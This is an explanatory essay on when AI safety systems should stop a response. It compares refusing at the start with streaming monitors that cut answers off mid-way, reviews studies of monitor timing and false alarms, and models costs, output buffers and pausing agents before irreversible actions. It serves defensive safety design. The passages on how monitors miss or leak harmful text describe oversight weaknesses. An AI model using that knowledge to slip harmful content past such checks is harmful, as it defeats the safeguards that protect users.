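How users feel about any of this is largely guesswork. The closest evidence comes from *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied answers that start badly for a different reason. In its system, a tiny model on a device such as a smartwatch immediately displays the first few words of an answer, and a large model elsewhere continues it. The large model cannot take those words back, so if they are wrong, it has to recover in view of the user.

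Cheng and colleagues had fifteen people rank three ways of recovering from a mistaken opening. They liked a natural bridging sentence best, a joke also did well, and an explicit "Correction:" came last. The study didn't cover refusals, so it doesn't show how people react when a safety system cuts an answer off. A smooth transition might also be wrong for dangerous advice, because the reader needs to know that the earlier sentences were unsafe. Cheng and colleagues recommend the explicit version when the stakes are high.

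The same study shows how quickly mistakes add up when a system displays text before checking it. The large model had to correct 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of sixteen-word openings.

When an agent refuses late, the main problem is that it may already have taken an irreversible action. For example, an agent that has emailed a private file can't unsend it by refusing to continue.

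### What an early refusal gives up

An early refusal avoids all of these problems when the request is harmful, but it denies the user an answer they should have had when the request isn't.

Refusing early also means deciding without the evidence that the answer would have provided. It leaves the provider with less to review, too. If a monitor stops an answer after two paragraphs, a reviewer can read them and judge whether stopping it was justified. After a refusal at the first word, the reviewer has only the request, so mistakes are harder to find and correct.

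Even a monitor that watches the answer can act too soon. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the timing of three monitors on 300 answers. Human annotators marked the explicitly harmful tokens, and the researchers treated the first one as the point where harm began. Two monitors trained on token-by-token labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to raise their alarms before that point. The researchers' own monitor, also called NExT-Guard, followed the annotators' timing more closely.

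NExT-Guard starts from an existing classifier built to classify finished answers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's hidden states into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. The researchers picked the features, typically 32, that best distinguished unsafe examples from safe ones. At each token, NExT-Guard adds up the strengths of these features, weighted by how well each separates the examples, and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

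Fang and colleagues attribute the early alarms to overfitting, in which the trained monitors react to alarming words regardless of context. That is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. Both monitors also had access to the request, so an alarm before the first harmful token might be a correct prediction. If the answer does turn harmful, an early alarm keeps the harmful text from leaking. It is a mistake only when harmless answers open the same way, and this test did not measure how often that happens. The researchers also chose answers in which the harmful part was easy to locate, which excludes answers that drift gradually into harm.

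On a broader set of tests, NExT-Guard averaged an F1 score of 84.3 on answers, compared with 77.0 for the best of the other streaming monitors. Most of that lead came from a single dataset, where it scored 88.8 and the next best monitor scored 63.7. On another dataset, it trailed by about three points. The evidence for better timing is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

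### Training a monitor on unfinished answers

Li and colleagues designed SCM-7B, one of the two early monitors, to make predictions from incomplete text. They wanted to solve a problem with classifiers trained only on complete answers, which developers often run repeatedly on an answer in progress as if each fragment were complete.

A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete answers wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. The same classifier stopped 36.8% of harmless answers when it checked every fragment. Checking fragments creates more chances for a false alarm, and fragments are unlike anything in the classifier's training.

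SCM learns from labels on individual words as well as on whole answers. Its training also penalises contradictions between the two, so an answer judged harmful should contain at least one harmful word. It stopped 2.3% of harmless answers and caught 97.2% of harmful ones. On average, it had processed the first 18% of a harmful answer before catching it, and it caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10%.

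As with TRACE and Kelp, these percentages don't show whether an alarm came before or after the harm began. In one example, an answer explains that poaching is illegal and damaging, then follows the word "However" with a guide for poachers. The monitor gave weight to such turning points. That can prevent a few words of instructions from leaking, but "However" is also common in harmless answers.

A developer can adjust the balance by choosing how many harmful tokens the monitor must count before it stops the answer. As Li and colleagues raised this threshold, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low threshold for a children's service and a higher one for customer support. Like TRACE's cumulative risk, the monitor's count never goes down.

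Both results depend on the test data. Only 160 of the roughly 12,800 harmful answers came from harmless requests, so the test provides little evidence about answers that become harmful unexpectedly. A false-alarm rate of 2.3% would also be far too high for ordinary traffic.

### Putting the costs together

Suppose that 1,000 of every million conversations contain a harmful request. One rule decides at the start, catching 80% of harmful requests and wrongly refusing 1% of harmless ones. Another decides after 50 tokens, catching 95% and wrongly refusing 0.1%. (The second false-alarm rate is about twice the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged.)

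| Outcome per million conversations | Decide at the start | Decide after 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers given in full | 200 | 50 |
| Harmful answers stopped after 50 tokens | 0 | 950 |
| Harmless requests refused | 9,990 | 999 |

Let a full harmful answer cost 1 unit, a 50-token leak cost *L* and a wrongly refused request cost *c*. The early rule then costs 200 + 9,990*c*, and the later one costs 50 + 950*L* + 999*c*. The later rule is better when

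$$L < \frac{150 + 8{,}991\,c}{950} \approx 0.16 + 9.5\,c.$$

If false refusals do no harm, the later rule is better as long as a 50-token leak does less than about 16% of the harm of a full harmful answer. If each false refusal does 1% as much harm as a full harmful answer, that limit rises to about 25%. If each does more than about 9% as much, the later rule is better even when the first 50 tokens do all the harm.

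The rough estimate of 9% for the first 50 tokens of a typical harmful answer is below all of these limits. That favours the later rule for long answers in which the harm is spread out, but not for short answers or those that give the dangerous detail in the first sentence.

People may mind being cut off more than being refused at once, but this barely changes the limit. If a false refusal counts as a loss of 0.02 in the middle of an answer and 0.01 at the start, the limit falls from 0.25 to 0.24, because the later rule makes a tenth as many false refusals as the earlier one.

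The frequency of harmful requests matters more. If each false refusal has a weight of 0.01 and only 100 requests per million are harmful, the later rule is always better, since nearly all the loss comes from refusing harmless requests. If 10,000 per million are harmful, the limit is 0.17. The type of harm matters too. For help with a biological weapon, even a million false refusals might be better than one full answer, so *c* is close to zero and the decision depends almost entirely on what the first 50 tokens reveal.

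A system can combine early and late refusal. Suppose it refuses at the start only when a request is very clearly harmful, then checks the rest after 50 tokens. The first check stops 500 harmful requests and wrongly refuses another 0.02% of harmless ones, and the two checks together still catch 950 harmful requests. Compared with checking only after 50 tokens, this avoids 500 leaks but adds about 200 false refusals, which is worthwhile if a leak is more than 0.4 times as bad as a false refusal.

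The same reasoning applies while an answer is in progress. If the answer is harmful with probability *p*, and a share *R* of the harm is still to come, stopping now costs less than letting it finish when

$$pR > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{R + c}.$$

With *c* at 0.01, this threshold is 1% at the start, 2% once half of the harm is out and 9% when only a tenth remains. Harm that is already out should not affect the decision, since stopping cannot recover it. The threshold rises because there is less left to save, so a monitor should become more reluctant to interrupt near the end, as people were when turning the hand took more effort. (The formula compares stopping now with never stopping. When more evidence is about to arrive and little can leak in the meantime, it may be better to wait.)

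### Holding text back before the user sees it

A provider can avoid some leaks by delaying what it displays. Li and colleagues describe the two extremes for a classifier that needs a complete answer. If the provider displays text as the model writes it, harmful content reaches the user before the classifier has judged it, but if the provider waits for the classifier, every user has to wait for the whole answer.

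A buffer is a compromise between the two. The system shows each token only after the model has written a further *B* tokens and the monitor has checked them. If the alarm comes *D* tokens after the harm begins and the model writes *r* tokens a second, then

$$\text{harmful tokens shown} = \max(0,\, D - B), \qquad \text{added wait} = \frac{B}{r}\ \text{seconds}.$$

With a buffer of 50 tokens and a speed of 50 tokens a second, the user waits one more second for the first word, and no harmful text reaches the user if the monitor raises an alarm within 50 tokens. The reset token added about the same delay on harmful prompts. The buffer delays only the start of the answer, because the system can release the last 50 tokens as soon as the model finishes and the monitor clears them.

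In the example, a buffer of this size removes the 950 leaks but makes a million people wait an extra second. It is worth using if each wait does less harm than 0.00095*L*. If a leak is 0.16 times as bad as a full harmful answer, that threshold is about 0.00015, so a provider would have to regard roughly 6,600 one-second waits as less bad than one full harmful answer. That is easy to accept for weapons but may not be for mild insults. If a first check that takes little compute picked out 5% of conversations, including all the harmful ones, only those users would have to wait, and the buffer would be worth using even if each wait were up to 20 times as bad.

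Showing an answer at reading speed could also give a monitor more time to check it. Cheng and colleagues cite an average of about four words a second for adults reading silently, and suggest showing the first words of an answer at a comfortable pace until the rest arrives. A safety system could pace the whole answer this way, so that the monitor would get steadily further ahead of anyone reading from the top. This would slow down people who skim or want to copy a block of code.

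None of this helps once an agent has acted. Hiding the sentence that reports a payment does not reverse the payment. The system has to hold the action itself until the check is complete, though it can let the agent read files freely and pause it only before it sends, pays or deletes. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* makes a similar point about devices that detect a person's intention to move and act on it before the person does. The device gains a fraction of a second, but the person loses the chance to reconsider, so the paper advises against triggering critical actions this way.

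Stopping an agent between two actions can also cause damage that finishing the task or refusing it at the start would have avoided. If an agent is moving a customer's records and a false alarm stops it after it deletes the old copy but before it saves the new one, the records are lost. A monitor for agents therefore needs to account for where a task can safely be stopped, as well as how likely the task is to be harmful.
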